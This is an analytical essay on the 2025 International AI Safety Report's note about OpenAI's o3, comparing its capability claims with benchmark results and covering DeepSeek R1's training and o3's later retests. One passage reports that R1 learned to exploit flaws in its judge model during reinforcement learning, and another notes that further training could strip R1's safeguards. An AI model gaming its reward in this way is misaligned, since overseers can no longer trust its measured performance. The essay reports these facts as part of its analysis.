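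Bengio was entitled to add the note because the procedures gave him the final say over the report's content, and the disclaimer assigns him "ultimate responsibility" for the report. Neither the report nor the UK Government's web page for it records that the Expert Advisory Panel reviewed the note. According to the web page, the report followed the agreed procedures and was thoroughly reviewed, with comments from civil society and industry. But these statements cover the report as a whole, and most of that work must have taken place before the note existed.

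Later publications in the series define the panel's role, though they are not much clearer about individual passages. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), a short report from November of that year, states that the panel "provided technical feedback only". The January note has no such statement. It would be safest to cite the note as Bengio's own assessment, not as a finding of 96 experts or a position that 30 countries had accepted.

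The others may still have agreed with the note. It was two pages long, so members of the panel could have read it in ten minutes, and Bengio may well have sent them a draft. But at least one senior adviser, Thomas Dietterich, might have worded it more cautiously, since he had wanted to see a replication before judging o3's significance.

### Would o3 have qualified as a source?

In the report's introduction, Bengio and the writers commit to using high-quality sources and list six signs of quality: a source makes an original contribution, engages with the existing literature, discusses objections in good faith, describes its methods clearly, highlights their limitations, and has influenced other scientists. They call these indicators, so a source did not have to meet all six.

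OpenAI's announcement was original and became influential within hours. It does badly on most of the other criteria because the company said little about its methods or the computing power it used. Mark Chen admitted on the livestream that several of the tests were becoming too easy, but that is a limitation of the tests rather than of OpenAI's methods.

Chollet's account of the ARC-AGI test is a much stronger source because it describes the test conditions in detail and discusses the model's failures, although he could only guess how o3 worked. The result that Bengio singled out as a breakthrough was therefore also the best documented, and it could probably have gone into the main text if it had come out three weeks earlier. The other scores would have been weaker sources. The writers had accepted OpenAI's own figures for o1, but OpenAI had also published a good deal of supporting material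 for that model, including results of safety tests it had commissioned from outside organizations.

Bengio calls the scores "early test results" that OpenAI "shared", so a careful reader can tell where they came from, but he doesn't say that the company ran most of the tests itself. The writers are more direct in the main text's section on loss of control, where they warn that economic incentives may bias the evidence companies collect about their own systems, which makes evidence from independent evaluators especially valuable. Bengio could easily have included a similar warning in the note.

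### When was it finished?

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, and the report came out on 29 January. Bengio refers to R1 as already released, so someone must have edited the note in those last nine days. The first draft was probably older, because Bengio begins by announcing "an important development", in the singular, which is o3. R1 appears halfway through as "another recent notable model", in a sentence that one could delete without disrupting the text around it. Two of the chart's sources are dated 2025, so work on the chart also continued into January.

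*2025 AI Safety Report*, a set of seminar slides by Knott from Victoria University of Wellington, presents the note under the heading "Stop press: o3" and calls it a "last minute" addition. Knott was describing how the note looked to a reader, but the dates support that description.

The note seems not to have changed after publication. The UK Government's page lists a single update, on 18 February 2025, which added the executive summary in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. The note is not part of the executive summary, so these translations may not have included it. The government later withdrew the page and moved the report to a dedicated website, where it said future updates would appear.

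## Which statements about AI capabilities in the main text were already out of date on publication?

The main text covers capabilities in section 1.2, on what general-purpose AI could do when the writers finished, and section 1.3, on what it might do in the coming months and years. The table below compares 14 statements from these sections with what was publicly known on 29 January 2025. Four were out of date, all of them based on test scores. No result published by then contradicted the statements about what AI could not do.

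A statement is "overtaken" if someone had published a better result than the figure it gives, "still true" if no known result contradicted it, and "too broad" if no result could have contradicted it. The o3 scores are the ones OpenAI announced in December, which were the only ones available in January. Some scores were lower in later tests of the released o3.

| Statement | Evidence in the main text | Best result known on 29 January 2025 | Verdict |
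|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches PhD-level experts on hard science questions | 70% on GPQA Diamond (o1-preview) | 87.7% (o3) | Overtaken |
| o1 can solve some real software problems | 41% of a sample of GitHub tasks | 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified (o3) | Overtaken |
| AI agents are improving quickly at software engineering | 45% on a subset of SWE-bench by August 2024 | 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified (o3) | Overtaken |
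| o1 does well in programming contests | 89th percentile on Codeforces | Rating of 2727, with about 174 people higher (o3) | Overtaken |
| AI can solve textbook maths and science problems up to a graduate level | Agreement of most experts | 25.2% on FrontierMath (o3) | Still true |
| Agents fail at tasks with many steps | Nearly 40% of 77 tasks, similar to people given 30 minutes | Nothing published for o3 | Still true |
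| Irrelevant details can throw off a model's reasoning | 17.5% drop in accuracy for o1-preview | Nothing published for o3 | Still true |
| AI cannot do useful household work with robots | Agreement of most experts | No result against it | Still true |
| AI cannot consistently avoid false statements | Agreement of most experts | No result against it | Still true |
| AI cannot carry out multi-day projects independently | Agreement of most experts | No result against it | Still true |
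| Performance grows roughly with the logarithm of computing power per problem | Two studies from 2024 | 11.8 more points on ARC-AGI for 172 times the computing power (o3) | Still true |
| Inference scaling is "potentially more effective" than earlier scaling | o1's results | o3's results | Still true |
| Sudden large improvements are rare but possible | A statistical study of past benchmark scores | From 32% (o1) to 87.5% (o3) on ARC-AGI | Too broad |
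| Progress could be slow, rapid or extremely rapid | Disagreement among experts | o3's results | Too broad |

### The four outdated scores

The International AI Safety Report includes a chart in section 1.2 that shows GPQA Diamond scores rising from 33% for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 49% for GPT-4o in May 2024 and 70% for o1-preview that September. o3 then scored about 88%, compared with 70% for both o1-preview and PhD-level experts, so AI had gone from matching the experts to clearly beating them on this benchmark.

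The two software figures are harder to interpret. The International AI Safety Report gives o1's score on a sample of GitHub tasks as 41% and, two paragraphs later, the best system's score on a "high-quality subset" of SWE-bench as 22% in April 2024 and 45% in August. Both descriptions fit SWE-bench Verified, but the report doesn't name it, so readers can't tell whether the figures are comparable. In OpenAI's December chart, o1 scored 48.9% on SWE-bench Verified. If the 41% comes from the same test, o1's own score rose by about eight points, perhaps because OpenAI used a better scaffold or a later version of the model.

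o1's 89th-percentile result on Codeforces means it did better than 89 of every 100 competitors. o3 was far above the 99th percentile, if OpenAI's estimate of its rating was right.

A reader could have predicted two of o3's scores closely from the main text alone. The GPQA score rose 21 points in the four months between GPT-4o and o1-preview. At that rate, it would have reached 87% by 20 December, and o3 scored 87.7%. The SWE-bench score rose 23 points in the four months to August. Another four months at that rate would have brought it to 68%, and o3 scored 71.7%.

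Some of this agreement must be luck. Two points are too few to establish a trend, GPQA scores could not have kept rising five points a month for much longer, and the best SWE-bench system other than o3 was well below the line by December, at 55%. Still, the writers had these figures and did not extrapolate from them, although section 1.3 extrapolates computing power and algorithmic efficiency.

### What most experts agreed AI could do

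The box at the start of section 1.2 contains two lists. According to the writers, most experts agreed that general-purpose AI could:

- assist programmers and perform small to medium-sized software engineering tasks
- create images that are hard to distinguish from real photographs
- hold fluent conversations in many languages
- find and summarise relevant information from many sources
- work with several kinds of data at once, such as text, video and speech
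- solve textbook maths and science problems at "up to a graduate level".

Most also agreed that it could not:

- perform useful robotic tasks such as household work
- consistently avoid false statements
- independently carry out long projects, such as programming or research projects that take several days.

The writers cite no survey for this agreement, so it presumably reflects the views of the people who wrote and reviewed the report.

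The o3 results raised doubts about only the entry on maths and science. AI could still solve the problems it described, but "up to" suggests a limit, which o3 had apparently exceeded by solving some of the research-level problems in FrontierMath. The entry was not wrong, because it referred to "textbook" problems and those in FrontierMath were new. By late January, though, telling policymakers that AI could solve some problems that take a specialist hours would have been more informative.

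### The best public model and the best known result

Section 1.2 of the International AI Safety Report states that it covers models and systems that are "publicly available today", which is a good defence against most of these criticisms. The public could not use o3 in January 2025, so on a strict reading, o3's scores could not make anything in that section out of date.

On 29 January 2025, the best known AI result was far ahead of what the best public model could achieve. The public model shows what employers, students and criminals can do with AI now, while the best known result shows what at least one company can build, and therefore what everyone else may be able to use in a few months.

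| Test | Figure in the main text | Best public result (at least) | Best known result (o3 preview) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 70% (o1-preview) | 78.0% (o1) | 87.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 45% (best system in August 2024) | 55% (best system) | 71.7% |
| Codeforces | 89th percentile (o1) | Rating of 1891 (o1) | Rating of 2727 |
| AIME 2024 | High enough to qualify for the US olympiad (o1) | 83.3% (o1) | 96.7% |

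o3 explains only part of the gap, because the main text was also behind the public models. OpenAI released the full version of o1 on 5 December, the day of the cutoff. On GPQA Diamond, o1 accounts for 8 of the 17.7 points between the main text's figure and o3's. On SWE-bench Verified, systems other than o3 account for 10 of the 26.7 points. Across these two tests, other systems account for roughly two fifths of the gap.

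The International AI Safety Report also didn't keep strictly to public systems. Section 1.2 describes two video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Meta's Movie Gen, although OpenAI opened Sora to the public only on 9 December and Meta had presented Movie Gen only as research. Readers could also easily miss the restriction to public systems, because it comes after the box and a page of definitions, and the lists in the box refer simply to "general-purpose AI".

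A more serious objection is that the report was meant to help governments prepare for future AI. According to its opening pages, it covers both the best systems of the day and "future systems that might be even more capable". New rules take months or years to draft. An official who started work on them after the Paris summit would have been writing for a world in which people could use o3 or something better, so o1-preview's 70% was mostly of historical interest to that official.

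The report in effect covered public systems in section 1.2 and future ones in section 1.3, so an unreleased model belongs in section 1.3, as evidence about the coming months. Section 1.2 can therefore be excused for not reflecting such a model, but only if readers could learn from section 1.3 what was about to happen. They could learn a good deal about how AI would improve, but much less about how fast.

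### The main text had the mechanism right

The main text of the International AI Safety Report described the approach that apparently produced o3 before the model became public. Section 1.2 suggests that the computing power a system spends on each problem might be a "general-purpose lever" for improving it, especially in science and technology. It reports that the gains are roughly logarithmic and warns that using more computing power per problem raises costs. Section 1.3 calls the approach behind o1 a "potentially more effective" way of scaling. A reader who understood these passages would not have been surprised that this approach produced an improvement, but would still have been surprised by how large it was.

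The most perceptive passage is in a discussion of whether developers will run out of training data. The International AI Safety Report explains there that o1 had improved largely by learning from its own chains of thought, through training based on which lines of reasoning had led to success. Bengio left this role of training out of the chair's note. The report adds that training on machine-generated data can work very well where a computer can check the results, as in maths and programming. It says it is unclear whether the method would work in fields such as medical research, where checking a result can take months or years of experiments.

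That distinction still holds in late 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, updated its measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes the gains in coding and maths to reinforcement learning, which is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

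The report also lists the lack of an up-to-date index of AI capabilities as an evidence gap, because what is known "quickly becomes outdated" as new models and techniques appear. It cites a review of 16 ways to improve a model after its initial training. These generally used less than 1% of the computing power of that training, but improved the model about as much as five times more training would have. If improvements take so little computing power, a list of what AI can do may become outdated within months even when nobody trains a larger model.

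### A forecast from slow to extremely rapid

The International AI Safety Report is much less specific about the speed of progress. It says capabilities could advance "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly", and that expert opinion and the available evidence support each possibility. No result could contradict this, and even o3's results were compatible with slow progress, since a plateau can follow a jump.

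An obvious complaint is that such a forecast is of little use to a policymaker. A forecast that tomorrow will be cold, mild or hot will be right, but nobody can use it to choose a coat. The AI forecast doesn't include the likelihood of each path. It also doesn't define the paths, so it is hard to tell even afterwards which one AI took.

One way to judge whether a statement was out of date is to look at the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take people. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reports that this length doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025 on METR's tests. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, November 2026) cites a doubling time of about 3.6 months. These rates correspond to growth of about 4 times a year in 2024, 6.5 times in 2025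 and 10 times in 2026.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises another METR estimate, that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times.

These figures rule out slow progress, at least on tasks of this kind, but the main text gives no way to decide whether a tenfold increase per year is rapid or extremely rapid. Even in August 2025, ryan_greenblatt described that year's progress as only somewhat faster than the historical rate, while someone else could call the same figures extreme.

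Disagreement among experts could justify the report's broad forecast. Some thought that larger training runs and refinements of existing methods could lead to AI that performs most cognitive tasks at a human level. Others saw fundamental limits in deep learning, the technique behind all these models, and expected that overcoming them would require conceptual breakthroughs. The report was supposed to represent the state of scientific opinion, and a narrow forecast would have hidden this disagreement or taken a side in it.

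A wide forecast can also be useful to someone with a narrow one, such as a minister who was counting on a plateau in late 2024, when much of the industry was debating whether progress had stalled. The International AI Safety Report said that nobody had scientifically established a breakdown of the main scaling laws (the regular relationships between a model's performance and the resources used to train it) "despite ongoing news reports". It also said that policymakers should take all three paths into account.

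I think this reply justifies the width of the forecast but not its vagueness. The International AI Safety Report could have expressed the disagreement in numbers, for example by including the scores contributors expected on a particular test by the end of 2025. It gave precise figures for the resources that go into AI. It projected that, if trends continued, by the end of 2026 developers would train some models with roughly 100 times the computing power of the largest models of 2023, and training algorithms would become about 27 times as efficient. Together, these gains are equivalent to about 2,700 times as much computing power. But the report described the effect of more computing power on capabilities as unclear, and that effect is what a policymaker most needs to know.

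Bengio's team seems to have noticed the problem. The second edition gives an equally wide range of outcomes up to 2030, from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration. But it adds more specific scenarios and forecasts, based on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, to help policymakers understand the range.

### What happened to the three things AI could not do

Household robotics was still a limitation of AI in February 2026. The 2025 International AI Safety Report had attributed the limitation to the difficulty of connecting general-purpose models to motor control and to a shortage of training data, since collecting it usually means running physical robots. It predicted that new methods, such as learning from videos of people, would "soon" ease the shortage. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that models were beginning to process complex sensor data to guide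 robots, but they still listed household work among the things that AI could not do.

**Consistently avoiding false statements** was also still on the list in February 2026. It was bound to stay there, because "consistently" means that one false statement is enough to fail, and people don't meet that standard either. Bengio and colleagues changed the wording to avoiding false statements "with very high reliability", which is a better test, although they don't say how high.

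The statement about **multi-day projects** is the only one that is partly out of date. Long projects were so hard because errors compound. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake will complete a 100-step project only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. Two studies cited in the main text found that real models' error rates grew even faster than a constant chance of error at each step would imply.

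METR measures progress on long tasks by the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it predicts an agent will succeed half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR establishes the length of most tasks by first timing skilled people on them. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still listed multi-day projects as out of reach. In May, METR warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which is already two working days.

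In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern". It could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By November, according to Faisal, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The limitation therefore probably stopped applying to well-defined tasks around the middle of 2026.

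AI does much less well on ordinary work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates for research tasks inside the company. In October 2026, agents completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Extrapolating from the two October figures to shorter tasks suggests that agents succeed half the time on tasks of roughly two hours, a small fraction of a working week.

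The gap is even larger at an 80% success rate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared company data with an extrapolation of METR's chart. According to the extrapolation, agents would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's own figure for its agents, which was about 12 minutes.

METR's method explains much of this difference. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most real work depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with a project. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, not what an experienced employee could do.

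The word "independently" also matters, because OpenAI's research intern works under human direction, and people still set the company's research priorities and judge which results to pursue. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

METR found something similar when it added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published this update as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. One new task was to design an evaluation of AI systems, which is METR's own line of work. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful.

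## What other results appeared between the cutoff and the Paris summit?

OpenAI's o3 was the most striking of about a dozen results from the 68 days between the cutoff and the end of the Paris summit. Most of the others were models that people could use. The table lists them with the figures their publishers reported. "Taken up" means the text of the chair's note names the result.

| Date | Result | Key figure | Status |
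|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December | OpenAI releases the full o1 | 78.0% on GPQA Diamond | In time, left out |
| 11 December | Google previews Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.1% on GPQA Diamond | In time, left out |
| 18 December | US and UK governments publish a test of o1 | 45% of 40 hacking challenges | In time, left out |
| 19 December | Google previews a reasoning version, Flash Thinking | 73.3% on AIME 2024 (January version) | In time, left out |
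| 27 December | DeepSeek publishes its report on V3 | 39.2% on AIME 2024 | In time, left out |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 | 79.8% on AIME 2024 | Taken up |
| 22 January | The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes its paper on Kimi k1.5 | 77.5% on AIME 2024 | Barely in time, left out |
| 23 January | Researchers release Humanity's Last Exam, a new benchmark | No model above 10% | Barely in time, left out |
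| 23 January | OpenAI releases Operator, an agent that uses a web browser | 38.1% on computer tasks (people: 72.4%) | Barely in time, left out |
| 31 January | OpenAI releases o3-mini | 87.3% on AIME 2024 | Too late |
| 2 February | OpenAI releases deep research, an agent that writes reports from web sources | 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam | Too late |

The full o1 missed the main text by a day, since the report covered only evidence published before 5 December. The sentence about R1 shows that Bengio could still change the note on 20 January, but he may not have been able to two or three days later. Omitting the December results is therefore harder to excuse than omitting those from late January.

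### Two governments test o1

The most useful result missing from the report was probably a government evaluation of OpenAI's o1. Before the model's release, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes compared it with o1-preview, GPT-4o and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In most of the tests, the models used software tools to complete practical tasks. The institutes' *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 was largely on par with the older models, except that it was better at hacking challenges involving cryptography.

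| Task | o1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges (US) | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking tasks at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice (UK) | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models, where 100% is the best human result (US) | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 57% | 58% |

In the hacking scores, a challenge counts as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. In the full technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) give standard errors of about eight points for the two US figures, so o1's ten-point lead could be partly luck. With a single attempt, the lead shrank to about five points.

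The newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, beat o1 at software engineering but scored only 16% on AIME 2024, compared with 79% for o1. So o1's large lead in competition mathematics didn't carry over to practical work with tools.

The institutes may have underestimated o1 because they tested an early version that had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, and they had little time to adapt their software to it. They also found that o1 kept solving hacking challenges after many steps, when the other models had mostly levelled off, which suggests that it could make better use of extra computing power.

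Still, this was independent evidence about the abilities of o3's direct predecessor outside standard tests, which Bengio said nobody knew about for o3. The UK institute hosted the report's secretariat, so the report's team probably knew about the test. Bengio could have added a sentence about it to give readers a concrete reason not to infer too much from o3's scores.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

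*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that is simpler than many outsiders had expected. DeepSeek started with V3, a conventional language model it had released in December. It first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without showing it any examples of good reasoning.

They gave the model questions with answers that a computer can check, such as maths problems with a known result or programming problems with a set of tests. For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts. A simple program rewarded an attempt for a correct answer and for putting the reasoning in a marked place before the answer. The training algorithm then compared each attempt with the other 15:

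*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of all *r*) / standard deviation of all *r*,

where *r*ᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*. If *A*ᵢ is positive, training makes the text of that attempt more likely in future, and if it is negative, less likely. (The algorithm also limits how far the model can change in one step.)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, it gets +3.87, so a rare success has a strong effect. But if all 16 fail, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method needs a good model to start with. Epoch AI considers getting a strong, cheap base model like V3 to be most of the difficulty.

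The reasoning itself was not graded, so a correct attempt in which the model tried one approach, found a mistake and started again received the same reward as any other correct attempt. On hard problems, attempts like this succeed more often than quick ones, so training made them more common and the chains of thought grew longer. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent.

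Guo and colleagues present this as reasoning that emerged by itself, which is slightly too strong. At step 8,200, they doubled the maximum length of an attempt, and both the score and answer length jumped. They also acknowledge that V3's training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may already have learned something from those.

R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with a few thousand readable examples and then repeated the reinforcement learning. It next retrained V3 on about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of which involved reasoning. A final round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

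The method works much less well where a computer can't check the answer. In that final round, DeepSeek used another model to judge general answers, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with more training R1 learned to exploit the judge's flaws. DeepSeek also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, where checking each attempt takes a long time. R1 doubled V3's score on AIME but scored only seven points higher than V3 on SWE-bench Verified, at 49.2%.

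R1 was also relevant to the December debate over whether o3 relied on an elaborate search or simply on more training. R1 matched o1 while writing a single chain of thought per answer, so a search wasn't necessary to reach that level. The o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024) had likewise credited large-scale reinforcement learning. These facts don't prove how o3 worked, but they made it more likely that the explanation was simply more training. Bengio could have cited R1 as public evidence that training mattered at least as much as inference scaling.

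### R1's scores

| Test | R1 | o1 (17 December version) | o3 preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8% | 79.2% | 96.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5% | 75.7% | 87.7% |
| Codeforces rating | 2029 | 2061 | 2727 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 49.2% | 48.9% | 71.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% | not announced |

R1 was about as good as o1 at mathematics and programming, worse at recalling facts, and far behind the o3 preview on every test for which OpenAI had announced results. DeepSeek's original paper gave results for both R1 and o1 on 11 benchmarks, and o1 was ahead on six. Epoch AI suspects o1 was slightly better overall, because companies tend to publish comparisons that favor their own models.

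The reported score for o1 on AIME 2024 is 79.2% in DeepSeek's table, 83.3% in OpenAI's December chart and 74.4% in the paper on Kimi k1.5. When OpenAI first presented o1 in September, it gave 74.4% for a single attempt and 83.3% for the most common answer among 64 attempts, which explains two of the three figures. R1's 79.8% is an average over single attempts, so comparing it with the 83.3% would wrongly suggest that R1 was behind.

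Outsiders could test R1 almost immediately. By 24 January, four days after its release, it shared first place with o1 and a Google model in one of the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from unnamed models and vote for the better one.

### What R1 cost

R1 cost about one twenty-seventh as much to use as o1. VentureBeat lists o1 at $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, and R1 at $0.55 and $2.19. Reasoning models generate many output tokens, so the output price matters most. An answer with 20,000 tokens of reasoning would cost $1.20 with o1 and about four cents with R1.

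The price gap is weaker evidence than it seems for the point Bengio uses R1 to make, that inference scaling is getting cheaper. Epoch AI thinks most of the gap came from OpenAI's large profit margin and DeepSeek's willingness to sell at close to cost, although it can't rule out that R1 was also more efficient. DeepSeek had worked on efficiency, since V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, but that doesn't explain a 27-fold difference in price.

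Kimi k1.5 would have been a clearer example of research that lowers costs. In *Kimi k1.5*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) used the same general kind of training as DeepSeek and found that long chains of thought made answers more accurate but also more expensive. According to *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, a second round of reinforcement learning that encouraged shorter answers cut the tokens per AIME problem by around 20%.

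The cost of training R1 may have mattered more than the price of using it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts V3's full training at 2.788 million hours of processor time, or about $5.6 million. DeepSeek didn't say in January how much the further training for R1 had cost. Epoch AI estimated about $1 million, and in a later revision of their paper, Guo and colleagues gave $294,000, about 5% of the cost of training V3. A company that already had a good language model could therefore add reasoning for very little money, though none of these amounts include salaries or failed experiments.

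### Why the open weights mattered

OpenAI let people use o1 only through its own service and hid the full chain of thought. DeepSeek (2025) released R1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, under a licence that lets anyone run, change and sell it. Once people have copied the weights, DeepSeek can't withdraw the model or control how they use it. Guo and colleagues themselves warn that further training could remove R1's safeguards.

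DeepSeek also allowed others to train their own models on R1's answers. It did this itself with six smaller models, retraining them on the 800,000 examples it had used for R1, without reinforcement learning. It reported that the two largest, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, matched OpenAI's o1-mini. The smallest has 1.5 billion parameters and can run on an ordinary personal device.

This made the method much easier to copy. A developer no longer had to find out how to train a model to reason, because examples from a model that could already do it were enough. Epoch AI suggests this is why a company like OpenAI would want to keep its models' chains of thought secret.

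### Between publication and the summit

OpenAI released o3-mini two days after the report came out, including to free users. At its highest setting, the model scored 87.3% on AIME 2024, more than R1 or o1, and it cost $4.40 per million output tokens. Within two weeks of R1's release, the price of this level of reasoning had fallen sharply at OpenAI too.

Deep research followed on 2 February, eight days before the summit. It ran on a version of o3, so paying customers could now use the model the note describes as unreleased, but only within this product.

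Deep research's score on Humanity's Last Exam also shows how quickly a new test can become outdated. The exam has thousands of expert questions in over 100 subjects and was designed to stay difficult after models had mastered older tests. Ten days after its release, the best score had risen from under 10% to 26.6%. Deep research could search the web and the earlier models could not, so the rise overstates how much the models themselves improved. In the *First Key Update*, Bengio still gave about 26% as the best models' score in August 2025.

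By the time delegates in Paris received the report, OpenAI had made two releases since the note, the report's most recent addition. Covering them would have required reopening the note after publication.

### Had the method already spread?

By 29 January, at least five developers besides OpenAI had presented reasoning models, two of them before the cutoff. Verdict, a business news site, dates a preview of DeepSeek's R1 to November 2024. *Reasoning Revealed* describes that preview as comparable to o1-preview on several mathematical and problem-solving tests and free for up to 50 messages a day. The Chinese company Alibaba released its own preview, QwQ, later that month. Google followed in December, and Moonshot AI in January.

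The fifth group, researchers at Berkeley, trained an open model that, as Verdict reports, rivalled o1-preview after 19 hours of training at a cost of about $450. They retrained an existing model on chains of thought that QwQ had written. This shows how little it cost to copy the ability once one open model had it, though the group did not replicate o1 from scratch.

Someone who read only the note would hardly have guessed any of this. They would probably have concluded, correctly, that one American company had made a breakthrough and that governments should find out more about its unreleased model. But governments also needed to know that several companies in two countries were using similar methods, and that anyone could download a model about as good as OpenAI's best public one.

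The difference affects how much time governments had. DeepSeek released R1 130 days after OpenAI first presented o1's results, and Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek was roughly six months behind the leading American companies. If these lags applied to o3, others would reach its level between late April and late June 2025. Policymakers could have used this crude estimate for planning.

There is a reasonable case for Bengio's choice. He meant the note to warn readers about the largest advance since the cutoff, and none of these other models was close to o3. He couldn't survey the whole industry in two pages, and the main text already explained the method and the risks of open weights. But he used his sentence on R1 to make a point about cost. The note would have been considerably more informative, without being longer, if he had written instead that R1 roughly matched o1 and that anyone could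 download it.

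## Did the o3 results hold up once others could test the model?

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, 117 days after announcing it, along with the smaller o4-mini. Outside testers soon found that the released o3 scored far below the o3 preview on ARC-AGI and FrontierMath, the two tests that had mattered most to the case for o3. On the other four tests, OpenAI's own scores for the released o3 were fairly close to the December scores. OpenAI never released the system that achieved the December results, so the lower scores don't show that those results were false.

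### What OpenAI changed

On the day of the release, ARC Prize added a notice to its December article that OpenAI had confirmed this was not the version ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), published six days later, lists the differences:

- The released o3 is a different model.
- It can process images, while the preview handled only text.
- Users can't give it as much computing power per problem as the preview had used.
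- OpenAI had trained the preview on ARC-AGI puzzles but did not train the released o3 on them directly. It has probably still seen some, because many of the puzzles are public.
- OpenAI tuned the released o3 for chat and other products.

In its release announcement, OpenAI (2025) also reported using about ten times as much computing power as for o1, both for reinforcement learning and for reasoning at the time of use, and said that performance was still rising. This supports the view that o3 came from more training of the same kind rather than from an elaborate new search method.

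| Test | o3 preview | Released o3 | Who tested the released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 75.7% (low compute), 87.5% (high) | 41% (low effort), 53% (medium) | ARC Prize |
| FrontierMath | 25.2% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 69.1% | OpenAI |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.7% | 83.3% | OpenAI |
| AIME 2024 | 96.7% | about 92% | OpenAI |
| Codeforces | 2727 | 2706 or 2517 | OpenAI |

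OpenAI published its scores as charts, and other sites copied them. The SWE-bench and GPQA figures here come from Beebom and the AIME figure from AI Stats' *o3*. The two sites that give a Codeforces rating list different numbers, 2706 on 42neurons and 2517 on AI Stats.

### ARC Prize's retest

ARC Prize tested the released o3 on its set of 100 semi-private puzzles, at three settings that control how long the model reasons. The model solved 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort.

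o3 produced no usable score at the high setting. It answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and mostly timed out or failed to respond on the rest. It got 82% of the 37 right, but they were not a fair sample, because earlier answers were more often correct and the unanswered puzzles tended to be ones that weaker settings also failed. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard.

Seven answers were also missing at medium effort, and ARC Prize counted them as wrong. Even if o3 had solved all seven of those puzzles, it would have scored 60%, still 16 points below the preview's lower score.

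Some of the drop may have come from using less computing power, and costs give a rough idea of the difference. The preview cost about $20 per puzzle at its low-compute setting. For the released o3, ARC Prize gives costs only on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles it had introduced in March, where the model cost $1.22 per puzzle at low effort and $2.52 at medium. If its costs on the original puzzles were similar, the preview's low-compute setting used roughly eight times as much computing power as the released o3 did at medium effort.

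Between its two settings, the preview had gained about five points for every tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, eight times as much would lift the released o3 from 53% to only 58%. But the released o3 gained 12 points when its cost merely doubled, which is equivalent to 38 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, eight times as much would more than close the gap. The gains probably shrink as the score rises, so the true effect should lie somewhere between these extremes, and computing power could explain anything from a small part of the drop to all of it. (Costs are also an imperfect measure of computing power, because they depend on OpenAI's prices.)

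Training on the puzzles may explain some of the rest, but it can't explain most of the progress from o1 to o3. The released o3 wasn't trained directly on the puzzles, yet it scored 21 points higher than o1 did at its best setting. ARC Prize found that other models writing a single chain of thought tended to level off at around 30%, and could only speculate about why o3 did so much better.

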